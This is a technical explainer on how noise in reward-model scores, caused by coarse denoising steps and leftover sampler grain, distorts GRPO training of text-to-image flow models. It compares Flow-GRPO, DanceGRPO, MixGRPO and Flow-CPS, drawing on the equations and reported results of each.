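# How noise in reward-model scores distorts the training of image generators

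## How an image generator is trained on a learned score

A text-to-image generator is a neural network that turns a written prompt into a picture. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of captioned images, which teaches it what pictures look like but not which ones people like. Many developers now add a stage of reinforcement learning. In this stage, the generator makes several images for a prompt, a second network called the reward model scores each one, and the training procedure makes the generator more likely to produce images like those that scored high. The reward model is usually trained on human preference data, and its score is a single number for each pair of image and prompt.

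This stage usually uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which came from work on language models. In May 2025, *Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) and *DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu et al., 2025) applied it to image generators. Less than a year later, the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (Liu, He and Li, 2026) counted more than 200 papers in the line of work that Flow-GRPO started.

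### From noise to image

Most of these generators are flow models. To train one, take an image $x_0$ and a sample of pure random noise $x_1$ of the same shape, and mix them:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

At $t=0$ the mixture is the image and at $t=1$ it is all noise. A point that travels along this line has the velocity $x_1 - x_0$. The network $v_\theta(x_t, t)$ gets the mixture, the time and the prompt, and training shrinks the squared distance between its output and the true velocity. Many different images could lie behind the same noisy mixture, so the network ends up with an average over them. Its output at every point and time makes up the velocity field. (In practice most systems do all this on a latent, a compressed version of the picture, and decode it into pixels at the end.)

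To generate a picture, the sampler starts from fresh noise at $t=1$ and follows the field back to $t=0$. At each step, it computes the velocity and moves a short distance. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the open model that Liu and colleagues trained, takes 40 steps by default. Denoising granularity is how finely the sampler divides the remaining path, and fewer steps make it coarser. Because the path is curved, long straight steps stray from it, which changes the finished picture's details and often its score.

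Following the field this way amounts to solving an ordinary differential equation (ODE). An ODE sampler is deterministic, so the same prompt and starting noise always give the same image. Liu and colleagues give two reasons why this is a problem for reinforcement learning. The first is that GRPO needs the probability of each denoising step under the model, and with deterministic dynamics it takes a lot of computation to estimate how the field spreads or squeezes nearby points. The second, more serious reason is that reinforcement learning works by trying alternatives and comparing their results, and a deterministic sampler can only produce alternatives for a prompt by changing the starting noise.

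Their remedy replaces the ODE with a stochastic differential equation (SDE). For a step of length $h$ toward the image, the update is

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - \Big[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\big(x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta\big)\Big]h + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,\epsilon, \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

The last term adds fresh random noise, and the extra term inside the square brackets keeps that noise from accumulating. Substituting the definitions of $x_t$ and the velocity shows that $x_t + (1-t)v_\theta$ is the network's own estimate of $x_1$, the noise in the mixture. Each SDE step therefore removes somewhat more estimated noise than the ODE step would, and adds new noise. Liu and colleagues prove that the continuous SDE gives $x_t$ the same distribution at every time as the ODE does, even though individual trajectories become random. With a handful of large steps, this holds only approximately.

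The noise strength is $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$, with $a = 0.7$ in the main runs. At $a = 0.1$ the reward rose slowly because the model explored too little. Raising $a$ from 0.7 to 1.0 brought no improvement, and much stronger noise degraded the images so badly that training failed.

### One training step

A GRPO step begins with a prompt $c$. The current generator makes a group of $G$ images for it with the SDE sampler (24 in Flow-GRPO), and the program stores every intermediate state along the way. The reward model scores the finished images, giving $R_1, \dots, R_G$. Each score then becomes an advantage:

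$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

In an invented example, four images score 0.29, 0.30, 0.31 and 0.34. The mean is 0.31 and the within-group spread (the standard deviation) is about 0.019, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60. Training will make the last image more likely and the first two less likely, and the third has no effect. Adding 0.5 to all four scores would not change the advantages. Some older methods train another network to predict the expected score. GRPO uses the group's mean instead, which saves the memory that network would need.

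Next comes the update. Under the SDE each denoising step is a draw from a Gaussian distribution whose center depends on the network's output, so the probability of the step that the sampler really took is easy to compute. Write $r_t^i(\theta)$ for that probability under the weights being trained, divided by its probability under the weights that generated the image. The training procedure maximizes

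$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\Big[\min\big(r_t^i A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_t^i, 1-\delta, 1+\delta)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}\Big],$$

averaged over prompts, where $T$ is the number of steps. The clipping limits how far one batch of images can move the model. With a positive advantage, the objective stops growing once a step has become $1+\delta$ times as probable as before. With a negative one, it stops growing once the ratio has fallen to $1-\delta$. Making a step more probable means, concretely, turning the velocity so that it points closer to where the random kick sent that image. The KL term, with weight $\beta$, penalizes drift away from the original model. For Gaussian steps it reduces to a weighted squared difference between the new velocity and the old one.

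The formula gives each image a single advantage. Because the reward model sees only the finished image, the usual practice is to copy that advantage to every denoising step that produced it, as Xue and colleagues do explicitly. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained GRPO for Precise Preference Alignment in Flow Models*, object that the final reward then cannot match the direction taken at any particular step. For example, if random noise is added at ten steps and the final image scores well, a step where the noise made the image worse is reinforced as much as the steps where it helped. Much of this should average out over enough groups, but any error in the score is also copied to all ten steps.

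### The reward models

Five scorers appear often in this literature. CLIP Score uses CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with the text that accompanied them on the web, and no human preferences went into it. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) proposed it for judging captions. The other four scorers learned from judgments of quality or preference: HPS-v2.1, an update of the model introduced in *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023); PickScore, from *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023); ImageReward, from *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023); and UnifiedReward, from *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025).

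| Reward model | Training data | Output |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP Score | 400 million image–caption pairs from the web | Cosine similarity between an image vector and a text vector, in practice about 0 to 0.4 before any rescaling |
| HPS-v2.1 | For v2, about 798,000 pairwise choices over 430,000 images (training and test together); for v2.1, "higher quality datasets" | One number; averages for the generators on its benchmark run from about 0.15 to 0.31 |
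| PickScore | 583,747 preference examples from users of a web app, on top of CLIP | Inner product of image and text vectors times a learned constant; around 22 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
| ImageReward | About 137,000 comparisons by trained annotators | One number, which can be negative |
| UnifiedReward | About 236,000 samples of image and video tasks, on top of a vision-language model | A score in words and digits, or a choice between two images |

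Xu and colleagues train the scoring function $f$ on human comparisons by minimizing $-\log \sigma\big(f(c, x_w) - f(c, x_l)\big)$, where $x_w$ is the image that the annotator ranked higher, $x_l$ is the one ranked lower, and $\sigma$ here is the logistic function. PickScore's objective is similar but allows for ties. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to the score of every image for one prompt would leave it unchanged. Scores are therefore meaningful only relative to other scores for the same prompt, as the HPS documentation warns. This suits GRPO, which compares images within one prompt and subtracts their mean score, removing any such constant.

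The scorers are useful but far from exact. PickScore agreed with the user's own choice 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human experts and 56.8% for random guessing, on a measure that gives half credit for some ties. Kirstain and colleagues call this superhuman, though they note that the experts did not know what the user had in mind when writing the prompt. HPS-v2.1 reaches 84.1% on its own test set and 66.8% on ImageReward's. Some of the shortfall comes from disagreement among people. Xu and colleagues found that their annotators agreed with one another on only 65.3% of pairs.

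The scorers are also probably less reliable within a GRPO group than their test accuracies suggest. The HPS data compare images from different generators, and an image from a weak model often loses to one from a strong model for obvious reasons. A GRPO group contains images from a single generator for a single prompt, so the differences are smaller. Newer scorers may reduce this weakness. For instance, *HPSv3* (Ma et al., 2025) aims for fine-grained ranking by using a vision-language model and a training loss that accounts for uncertainty.

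### What Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO each changed

Besides the SDE sampler, Flow-GRPO introduced shorter training trajectories. The generator takes 10 steps to make each image during training and the full 40 in use. This made training more than four times faster without lowering the final reward. The ten-step images have visible faults, including drifting colors and blurred fine detail. Liu and colleagues argue that these do little harm because GRPO needs only to know how images rank within a group. That argument is reasonable as long as the faults don't change the ranking.

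Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on three tasks. Its accuracy rose from 63% to 95% on GenEval, a benchmark that checks object counts, colors and positions with an object detector, and from 59% to 92% at rendering text in the image. The rewards for those two tasks follow fixed rules. The third task used a learned score, PickScore, and its average rose from 21.72 to 23.31. They kept the KL term in all three tasks because runs without it reached equally high rewards but lost image quality or variety, a case of reward hacking.

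DanceGRPO works with flow models and older diffusion models, for both images and video. It gives every image in a group the same starting noise, so the images differ only through the noise added during denoising. Xue and colleagues report that separate starting noises led to unstable training and reward hacking in video generation. They drop the KL term by default because they saw little difference without it, and they skip a random 40% of the denoising steps in each update to save computation.

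Xue and colleagues also train on more than one reward model at a time. Because the models' scales differ so much, they compute an advantage from each model separately and add the advantages. Results for FLUX.1-dev, another open flow model, show why they use more than one. Training on HPS-v2.1 alone raised that score from 0.304 to 0.372, but CLIP Score fell from 0.405 to 0.376, and they describe the look that such training tends to produce as "oily". With CLIP Score added to the reward, HPS-v2.1 reached only 0.343, but CLIP Score rose to 0.427 and the pictures looked more natural.

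### What a score contains

The oily pictures scored well, so the score must contain something besides quality. A simple way to keep track is to split it into three parts:

$$R = \text{quality} + \text{consistent bias} + \text{error from incidental generation details}.$$

The score should measure quality, meaning how well people would judge the picture to look and to fit the prompt. Consistent bias is a fixed tendency of the reward model to favor some kind of image. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) saw images drift toward oversaturated colors when training on HPSv2, and toward an unnatural darkness when training on UnifiedReward. Incidental error depends on how the sampler happened to finish the picture. When Zhou and colleagues finished the same noisy state with different numbers of steps, the content stayed much the same but the HPS-v2.1 score changed. Bias and incidental error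 together make up the score error.

Nobody can observe the three parts separately, and the boundaries between them depend on what the score is used for. If a coarse finish blurs a face, a reward model that gives the picture a lower score is right about that picture. The lower score may still be an error for training, because the update should depend on whether the denoising direction was good, and a user will later finish that direction in 40 steps, with the face sharp. The boundary between bias and incidental error can also shift. Suppose a reward model always favored the texture that ten-step sampling leaves behind. This would look like incidental error in a study that varied the step count, but in a training run that used only ten steps it could act as a steady bias toward images with more of that texture.

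Score error is also different from sampler noise, the random $\epsilon$ in the SDE update. The sampler deliberately adds this noise to the latent, and without it, all the pictures in a group with shared starting noise would be identical. When the noise improves a picture's composition and raises its score, exploration is working as intended. Score error is an error in the number that the reward model returns, and it can be large even when the sampler is deterministic. Sampler noise can contribute to score error when some of it remains in the finished image as grain and the reward model scores the grain.

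## How the number of denoising steps changes an image's score

The error from the number of ODE steps is the simplest incidental error to study, because no randomness enters between the noisy state and the score.

### Why longer steps change the texture

To take one ODE step of length $h$, the sampler computes the velocity once, at the start of the step, and then moves in a straight line:

$$x_{t-h} = x_t - h\,v_\theta = \Big(1-\frac{h}{t}\Big)x_t + \frac{h}{t}\,\hat{x}_0, \qquad \hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta.$$

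This is an Euler step, and $\hat{x}_0$ is the network's current estimate of the finished image. The right-hand form shows that each step moves the state a fraction $h/t$ of the way toward $\hat{x}_0$. Li, Cui and colleagues (2025) use the same identity in *MixGRPO* to adapt faster samplers to flow models.

That estimate changes as the noise is removed. Early on it is a blurred average of many possible images, and it gains detail as fewer candidates remain. The exact path continually bends toward the updated estimate, while a long straight step keeps heading for the old one. The gap between the two is the discretization error. For a single step of size $h$, it is roughly $h^2/2$ times the rate at which the velocity changes along the path. The number of steps grows as $1/h$, so the total error is roughly proportional to $h$, and halving the number of steps about doubles the error.

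The last step matters most for texture. At that step $h=t$, so the fraction is 1 and the finished picture is the network's last estimate. If the sampler starts at $t=15/16$ and spaces its steps evenly, that estimate comes from a mixture that is 1/16 noise with 15 steps and 3/16 noise with 5 steps. Noise at the 3/16 level can still hide strands of hair or blades of grass, so many textures fit the mixture and the network returns something close to their average.

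A toy case shows the size of the effect. Take an "image" that is one number, normally distributed around zero with standard deviation $s$ from picture to picture. The ideal estimate is then

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{(1-t)s^2}{(1-t)^2s^2+t^2}\,x_t,$$

and the exact path ends at $s\,x_t/\sqrt{(1-t)^2s^2+t^2}$. Let $s=1$ stand for a strong feature, such as the brightness of a large area, and $s=0.1$ for faint texture. Euler steps from $t=15/16$ give these fractions of the exact result:

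| Steps | Strong feature ($s=1$) | Faint texture ($s=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 92% | 75% |
| 7 | 84% | 51% |
| 5 | 79% | 38% |

The sign never changes, so bright areas stay bright and the picture keeps its content, but at 5 steps it loses more than half of its texture. The percentages won't carry over to real image generators, because real images have millions of interacting features and a trained network is not an ideal estimator.

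The blur comes from following a velocity measured at one point, and training the network to predict the average velocity over a whole step can avoid much of it. *Extending One-Step Image Generation from Class Labels to Text* (2026) compares an ordinary flow model with a version adapted to this method, called MeanFlow. The ordinary model's pictures were blurred at 1 to 8 steps. The MeanFlow pictures were fairly sharp even at one step, and at 8 steps they looked about as good as the ordinary model's at 30.

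### One noisy state, several finishes

Zhou and colleagues studied how the number of denoising steps affects an image's score. Their sampler takes 16 steps in training and adds random noise at only one of them, which makes the images in a group diverge. If that step is the first, 15 steps remain, and the sampler can take all 15, roughly every second one (7) or every third one (5). If the random step is the eighth, the sampler can take 8, 4 or 2 more steps.

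Zhou and colleagues found the changes in HPS-v2.1 score mentioned earlier by finishing the same perturbed state in these different ways. The resulting images differed in fine details and textures. Everything up to the end of the random step was identical, so the difference in score comes only from how the sampler finished the image, not from how good that step's direction was. They add that these discrepancies change the advantages within a group and sometimes "even the optimization direction", meaning that the update discourages an image it should reinforce, or the reverse.

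Their evidence for this is a figure with example images, which shows that the effect exists but not how large it usually is or how often it matters. They also suggest, as an intuition, that a really good direction should still rank high in its group at every granularity, even though its absolute quality varies. This is plausible for directions that are better because of their composition, but less so for those that are better because of their detail, which a coarse finish may wipe out.

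### Average scores at 10, 20 and 50 steps

The same paper has numbers that bear on the question, in the baseline rows of tables meant for comparing trained models. Zhou and colleagues generated pictures with the untrained FLUX.1-dev at 10 and 20 steps, and at the 50 steps of their main evaluation:

| Reward model | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS-v2.1 | 0.289 | 0.300 | 0.305 |
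| ImageReward | 0.939 | 1.034 | 1.040 |
| UnifiedReward | 3.504 | 3.575 | 3.621 |
| PickScore (divided by 100) | 0.225 | 0.226 | 0.226 |
| CLIP Score | 0.388 | 0.389 | 0.388 |

HPS-v2.1, ImageReward and UnifiedReward scores all rise with the number of denoising steps, mostly between 10 and 20. This is consistent with an error that shrinks in proportion to step length. From 10 to 50 steps, the HPS-v2.1 score rises by 0.016, about a quarter of the 0.068 that the same model gained in a full DanceGRPO training run on that score alone.

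CLIP Score doesn't change with the number of steps, likely because the captions CLIP was trained on tend to name objects and settings, which are already in place at 10 steps. Scores from models trained on human judgments also reflect how finished the image looks, as they should if people care about it. PickScore rises by only 0.001, but its range is narrow. Xue and colleagues saw it go from 0.224 to 0.230 in the DanceGRPO run just mentioned. Because the table gives only three decimals, we can't tell whether PickScore is insensitive to step count or just reported too coarsely.

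These scores are averages for one generator, reported without error bars. The 10-step images were denoised coarsely from the first step, whereas the images in the granularity comparison differed only at the end of denoising. Step count is also not the only incidental factor that affects the scores. Li and colleagues evaluated the untrained FLUX.1-dev on the 400 test prompts of the HPS benchmark too, and got 0.313 on HPS-v2.1 and 3.370 on UnifiedReward. The UnifiedReward score is 0.25 below what Zhou and colleagues report, about twice the effect of going from 10 to 50 steps. Neither paper explains the gap, which may come from different versions or settings of the scorer. Scores are therefore safer to compare within the table above than between papers.

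### Shared and image-specific shifts

It would be natural to conclude that training on coarse pictures distorts the learning signal by something like 0.016. That doesn't follow, because GRPO only compares images within a group. Let $q_i$ be the score that image $i$ would get after a very large number of steps, and write its score after $n$ steps as

$$R_i(n) = q_i + b(n) + d_i(n),$$

where $b(n)$ is the average shift in the group and $d_i(n)$ is what is left over for image $i$, so that the $d_i(n)$ sum to zero. Subtracting the group's mean gives

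$$R_i(n) - \bar{R}(n) = q_i - \bar{q} + d_i(n).$$

The shared shift $b(n)$ drops out, like any constant added to the whole group's scores, and only the image-specific shifts $d_i(n)$ alter the comparison. (This requires the sampler to finish every image of the group with the same number of steps. In a mixed group, the difference between $b(15)$ and $b(5)$ would count for or against individual images.)

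Small changes in score can reverse the ranking of two images. In an invented example, the prompt asks for a fox in tall grass. Image A is a close-up full of fur and grass, and image B shows the fox against a plain sky. After 15 steps, A scores 0.310 and B scores 0.306. After only 5 steps, A has lost more texture, so its score is 0.012 lower, at 0.298, while B's is only 0.004 lower, at 0.302. B now ranks higher. The shared shift of −0.008 doesn't affect the ranking, so the reversal comes from the remaining −0.004 for A and +0.004 for B.

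The table of averages is evidence of shifts shared across images, but it doesn't show how much the shift varies from image to image. The average would fall by 0.016 at 10 steps if every image lost 0.016, but it could also fall by that much if some lost 0.05 and others gained. Individual CLIP scores could also change even though their average stays flat, because increases and decreases could cancel out. The figure with example images illustrates image-specific shifts but doesn't measure them.

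It is hard to guess how much the score shifts from coarse steps differ between images in a real GRPO group. The images share a prompt and often the starting noise, so they tend to have similar amounts of texture, and coarse steps may lower their scores by about the same amount. But this similarity also keeps their scores close together, so a small difference in the shifts can change their order. HPS scores seem especially vulnerable to such changes. *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) compares eight evaluation metrics across several generators and finds that the narrow distributions of HPSv2-type scores make ties in a ranking more likely.

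One could settle the matter with a simple computation by finishing every state of many groups at 15, 7 and 5 steps, ranking the images each time, and counting how many pairs change order. Zhou and colleagues do not report a rank correlation or reversal rate, and no one appears to have published either for any flow model inside a GRPO group.

The closest measurement comes from work on previews, where a user looks at quick drafts and picks one to render in full. *Unlocking Few-Step Diffusion for Faithful Previews* (2026) ranks eight candidates by the scores of their few-step previews and again by the scores of their full-step pictures, using two older diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. The Spearman rank correlation between the two rankings (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) averaged 0.387 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.421 on SDXL with the paper's own method, and 0.298 and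 0.319 with competing methods. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, 36 to 40% of pairs change order at these correlations, compared with 50% by chance.

With a standard solver at three steps, the correlation between the preview's PickScore and the final image's ranged from 0.16 to 0.40, depending on how strongly the sampler pushed the image toward the prompt. Choosing the image with the highest preview score gave a final image that scored 0.49 to 0.70 points below the best of the eight. For comparison, Flow-GRPO's full training run on PickScore raised the score by about 1.6 points, though with a different generator.

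So the number of steps can greatly change how images rank. Three steps is an extreme case, and 5, 7 or 15 steps should preserve more of the order. But images that share their starting noise may be harder to rank than independent candidates. Given the preview results, reversals in GRPO groups are likely, but their frequency is hard to estimate.

*Faster and Better Alignment for Flow Matching Models via Step-aware Advantages* (2026) reports higher correlations, between 0.68 and 0.88, between scores of early image estimates and scores of the finished pictures across 1,000 prompts. Some prompts score higher than others at every stage, which raises the correlation. GRPO subtracts these differences between prompts, so the reported values don't measure how well early scores rank images from the same prompt.

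### Why training uses few steps anyway

Training uses fewer denoising steps to reduce computation. Liu and colleagues explain in their survey that every update needs a full set of images for each prompt, and that each denoising step of each image takes a complete pass through the network. Flow-GRPO uses 10 steps in training instead of the full 40, which cuts the passes for a group of 24 images from 960 to 240. This practice is called denoising reduction.

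In Liu and colleagues' Flow-GRPO experiments, using 10 steps did not lower the final reward, but going down to 5 did not reliably speed up training and sometimes slowed it. Generating a 5-step image takes half as many passes as a 10-step one, so each image must have improved the model correspondingly less. The paper doesn't explain why, but possible causes are score error and inaccuracy in the SDE sampler when it adds its noise in a few large steps.

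Later work often cites the 10-step result to justify training with few denoising steps in general. *VGGRPO* (2026), a method for training video generators, adopts the strategy on the grounds that the reward still ranks better samples above worse ones at reduced quality. The original experiments support a narrower claim. Two of the three rewards, for object layout and rendered text, depend mainly on content, which long steps preserve. The third was PickScore, whose average barely changes with the number of steps in the FLUX.1-dev table. Liu and colleagues did not train on HPS-v2.1, whose average changes clearly.

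Training on FLUX.1-dev tends to use more denoising steps than Flow-GRPO does, but fewer than the finished model will use. *V-GRPO* (2026) trains with 16 or 25 steps at a resolution of 720 × 720 and evaluates with 50 steps at 1024 × 1024. Zhou and colleagues also train with 16 steps and evaluate with 50. Their finest granularity, 15 remaining steps, is therefore coarser than what a user gets, and a direction that scores well at all three granularities has still not been tested at the full step count.

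Some of the best evidence on how coarse finishes affect training comes from MixGRPO, which adds random noise only inside a window of four steps and uses the ODE sampler before and after it. In a faster variant, Li and colleagues shorten the part after the window with a second-order solver, which uses the previous image estimate to follow the curve more closely than straight steps do. They warn that too few steps will lower image quality and let errors build up in the rewards, but their results show little sign of this. With the window fixed at the first four steps, the model trained with all 25 steps scored 0.354 on HPS-v2.1 and 1.580 on ImageReward, while the one trained with 8 steps in total scored 0.357 and 1.624. The results were less consistent when the window moved during training, with HPS-v2.1 scores of 0.362 for an average of 16 steps and 0.344 for an average of 13. If coarse finishes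 often reversed the order of images in a harmful way, the 8-step run should have scored lower. Perhaps the shifts in score were mostly shared across images, or the image-specific ones averaged out over many groups.

Shortening the part before the window, however, reduced ImageReward from 1.528 to 1.235 in an otherwise identical comparison. PickScore fell from 0.236 to 0.223, below the untrained model's 0.227. The training images lost fine detail and became oversaturated, and this got worse as training went on. All images in a group had the same error when they entered the window, because they had started from the same noise and followed the same deterministic path. Li and colleagues explain the damage by saying that the randomness inside the window amplifies the solver's errors and that the steps before the window determine which states the model learns from. Subtracting the group's mean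 removes a shared shift from the scores, but the model still trains on states that accurate sampling would not have produced.

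## How leftover sampler noise changes the score

Coarse ODE steps remove texture from an image, whereas the SDE sampler can add false texture. Some of the random noise it injects for exploration may remain when the reward model scores the image. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching*, found obvious grain in images from the samplers of Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, with more grain at stronger noise settings. They argue that reward models often score and rank such images wrongly, and they trace the grain to how the sampler's update balances the noise it removes against the noise it adds.

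### Where the extra noise comes from

The proof by Liu and colleagues that the SDE preserves the distribution of $x_t$ holds only for infinitely short steps. To see what happens with long ones, write the ODE step as a mixture of the predicted image $\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta$ and the predicted noise $\hat{x}_1 = x_t + (1-t)\,v_\theta$:

$$x_t - h\,v_\theta = \big(1-(t-h)\big)\hat{x}_0 + (t-h)\,\hat{x}_1.$$

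These are the same weights that the network saw in training for a mixture at time $t-h$. The SDE update, rewritten in the same way, becomes

$$x_{t-h} = \big(1-(t-h)\big)\hat{x}_0 + \Big(t-h-\frac{\sigma_t^2h}{2t}\Big)\hat{x}_1 + \sigma_t\sqrt{h}\,\epsilon.$$

The predicted image still has the right weight, but the noise now has two parts, one predicted and one fresh. They are independent, so their variances add, and the total noise level is

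$$\sqrt{\Big(t-h-\frac{\sigma_t^2h}{2t}\Big)^2+\sigma_t^2h} \;=\; \sqrt{(t-h)^2+\frac{(\sigma_t h)^2}{t}+\Big(\frac{\sigma_t^2h}{2t}\Big)^2}.$$

The scheduled noise level is $t-h$. Both extra terms are positive whenever the sampler adds any noise, so the actual level is too high.

*PRECISE* (Zou, Huang et al., 2026) confirms the excess noise and explains it. The sampler keeps the velocity fixed during each step, so it doesn't start removing the noise added in that step until the next one. An exact solution would update the velocity in response to the new noise and start removing it immediately. The difference hardly matters when steps are very short.

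Flow-GRPO's default setting gives $\sigma_t = 0.7$ at $t=0.5$. For evenly spaced steps, the next state then has these noise weights:

| Steps in total | Scheduled level | Predicted noise | Fresh noise | Actual level | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.4375 | 0.407 | 0.175 | 0.443 | 1% |
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.351 | 0.221 | 0.415 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.128 | 0.350 | 0.373 | 49% |

With four steps, the fresh noise alone exceeds the allowance. Four steps is realistic because FLUX.1-schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1, normally uses that many.

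Excess noise in the middle of denoising makes the network's input noisier than its time value indicates, so the velocity it predicts may be wrong. Excess noise at the last step remains in the final image. With ten even steps, the last one starts at $t=0.1$ and should end with no noise. The formula instead gives a noise level of 0.079 with Flow-GRPO's default setting and 0.105 with DanceGRPO's default of a constant $\sigma_t=0.3$. Wang and Yu likewise find that DanceGRPO's error is large near the end of denoising, while Flow-GRPO's is worst near the start.

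### An update that keeps the noise level

Wang and Yu's correction follows DDIM, a 2021 sampler for diffusion models that can add fresh noise without raising the total. If $s$ is the weight of the fresh noise, the update is

$$x_{t-h} = \big(1-(t-h)\big)\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{(t-h)^2-s^2}\;\hat{x}_1 + s\,\epsilon, \qquad s=(t-h)\sin\frac{\eta\pi}{2}.$$

The squares of the two noise weights sum to $(t-h)^2$ whatever $s$ is, so the noise level always matches the schedule. $\eta$ runs from 0, which adds no fresh noise, to 1, which replaces all the predicted noise with fresh noise. In the four-step example with $\eta=0.7$, the weights are 0.113 for predicted noise and 0.223 for fresh noise, and their squares sum to $0.25^2$. At the last step $t-h$ is zero, so both noise terms vanish and the finished picture is $\hat{x}_0$. Wang and Yu call the method Coefficients-Preserving Sampling, or Flow-CPS.

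They also offer an SDE version whose noise strength is proportional to the remaining noise level. Its excess at four steps is only 0.8% even at $\eta=1$, partly because it adds less noise. So an SDE sampler can avoid visible grain, but Flow-GRPO's and DanceGRPO's noise schedules leave it when the steps are long.

Savani, Kveton and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models*, independently reached almost the same update. They noticed that Flow-GRPO's training images were noisy and reasoned that reward models trained on clean images would score them less reliably. Their version sets $s=\eta(t-h)\sqrt{1-t}$ with $\eta=0.9$, which adds no fresh noise at the start or end and the most when $t$ is around two thirds. They limit early noise because it affects the final image more than later noise does.

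Their appendix has a plus sign where the predicted-noise weight of Flow-GRPO's update needs a minus, which overstates the excess noise. In the four-step example, this error would give a noise level of 0.51 instead of 0.37. The correct formula still gives too much noise, so their conclusion holds. They report that the new sampler substantially improved training, both for ordinary Flow-GRPO and for their own method, which rewards individual denoising steps.

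### Training on cleaner images

Wang and Yu trained several generators with the old samplers and with Flow-CPS:

| Reward | Generator | Untrained | Old sampler | Flow-CPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | FLUX.1-dev | 22.06 | 23.90 (Flow-GRPO) | 24.25 |
| PickScore | FLUX.1-schnell | 21.86 | 23.39 (Flow-GRPO) | 23.78 |
| HPSv2 | FLUX.1 | 0.304 | 0.364 (DanceGRPO) | 0.377 |
| Text rendering | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.579 | 0.966 (Flow-GRPO) | 0.975 |
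| GenEval | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.63 | 0.97 (Flow-GRPO) | 0.97 |

For PickScore, FLUX.1-dev used 6 steps in training and 28 in evaluation, while FLUX.1-schnell used 4 in both. Both samplers used $\eta=0.9$. The evaluation images contained no added noise, so cleaner test images can't explain Flow-CPS's lead, and the model must have learned more in training. For GenEval, the generator used 10 steps in training and 40 in evaluation, with $\eta=0.7$ and a KL term. Without the KL term, Flow-GRPO scored 0.95 and Flow-CPS scored 0.94.

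The generator used for the HPSv2 row is unclear, because Wang and Yu name FLUX.1-schnell in their results table but FLUX.1-dev in the caption of the training curves. FLUX.1-dev is more likely, because Xue and colleagues report the same starting score, 0.304, for it.

The preference scores improved, but the GenEval score did not. Grain probably affects preference scorers more because they respond to texture and finish, while GenEval's object detector can usually still find and count three oranges in a slightly noisy picture. Text rendering, where the error fell from 3.4% to 2.5%, may be moderately sensitive to grain, since noise can break up thin strokes. However, Wang and Yu attribute the GenEval tie to saturation, and a score of 0.97 does leave little room to improve. An unsaturated detection task would help distinguish between the two explanations.

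In the GenEval runs, Flow-CPS reached the same final score in fewer updates, which hints that grain isn't the only factor. If the detector mostly ignores grain, something else about the new method must have sped up learning.

The argument about rankings also has a gap. Every image in a group has the same excess noise level, so grain disturbs the learning signal only when it lowers some images' scores more than others. This is plausible, since the random pattern differs from image to image and the same grain is more obvious on a clear sky than on gravel. Wang and Yu show noisy pictures and better training results, but they do not score the same pictures with and without the grain to count how many change rank.

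### What else changed between the runs

The HPSv2 comparison used DanceGRPO's default noise setting of 0.3 and a setting of 0.7 for Flow-CPS. The DanceGRPO baseline may also have been weak. Xue and colleagues' own DanceGRPO run on HPS-v2.1 reached 0.372, which would cut Flow-CPS's lead from 0.013 to 0.005 if the two setups are comparable.

The same noise setting can produce different amounts of exploration in the two samplers. At $t=0.5$ with ten steps and a setting of 0.7, fresh noise makes up 28% of the noise variance under Flow-GRPO's sampler and 79% under Flow-CPS. Some of Flow-CPS's faster learning could therefore come from trying more varied alternatives. Liu and colleagues found no benefit from raising Flow-GRPO's noise setting from 0.7 to 1.0, but this doesn't rule out that explanation, because stronger exploration in that sampler also brought more grain.

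Wang and Yu changed the log-probability as well. For a Gaussian step with mean $\mu_\theta$, it is

$$\log p_\theta(x_{t-h}\mid x_t) = -\frac{\lVert x_{t-h}-\mu_\theta\rVert^2}{2s^2}+\text{const}.$$

Flow-CPS drops the denominator $2s^2$ at every step because $s$ is zero at the last one. This avoids dividing by zero, but it also changes how much each step contributes to the update. A step's contribution is normally proportional to $1/s$, and without the denominator it is proportional to $s$, so late steps, which have little noise, count for less and early steps count for more.

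Applying this change alone to Flow-GRPO, with the old sampler, sped up training at first, but the final performance was comparable to that of the original formula. Flow-CPS did not converge with the denominator in place. The new formula can therefore explain some of the early speed, but probably not the higher final PickScores.

### A comparison with the rest of the setup fixed

Zou and colleagues compared the samplers in one codebase, changing only the sampler and its noise setting. They trained on PickScore, CLIP Score and HPS-v2.1 together and included their own sampler, PRECISE. The final PickScores were:

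| Generator and steps | Flow-GRPO | Flow-CPS | PRECISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 10 steps | 23.24 | 23.67 | 23.75 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 30 steps | 23.23 | 23.29 | 23.42 |
| FLUX.2 Klein, 20 steps | 22.59 | 22.49 | 22.79 |

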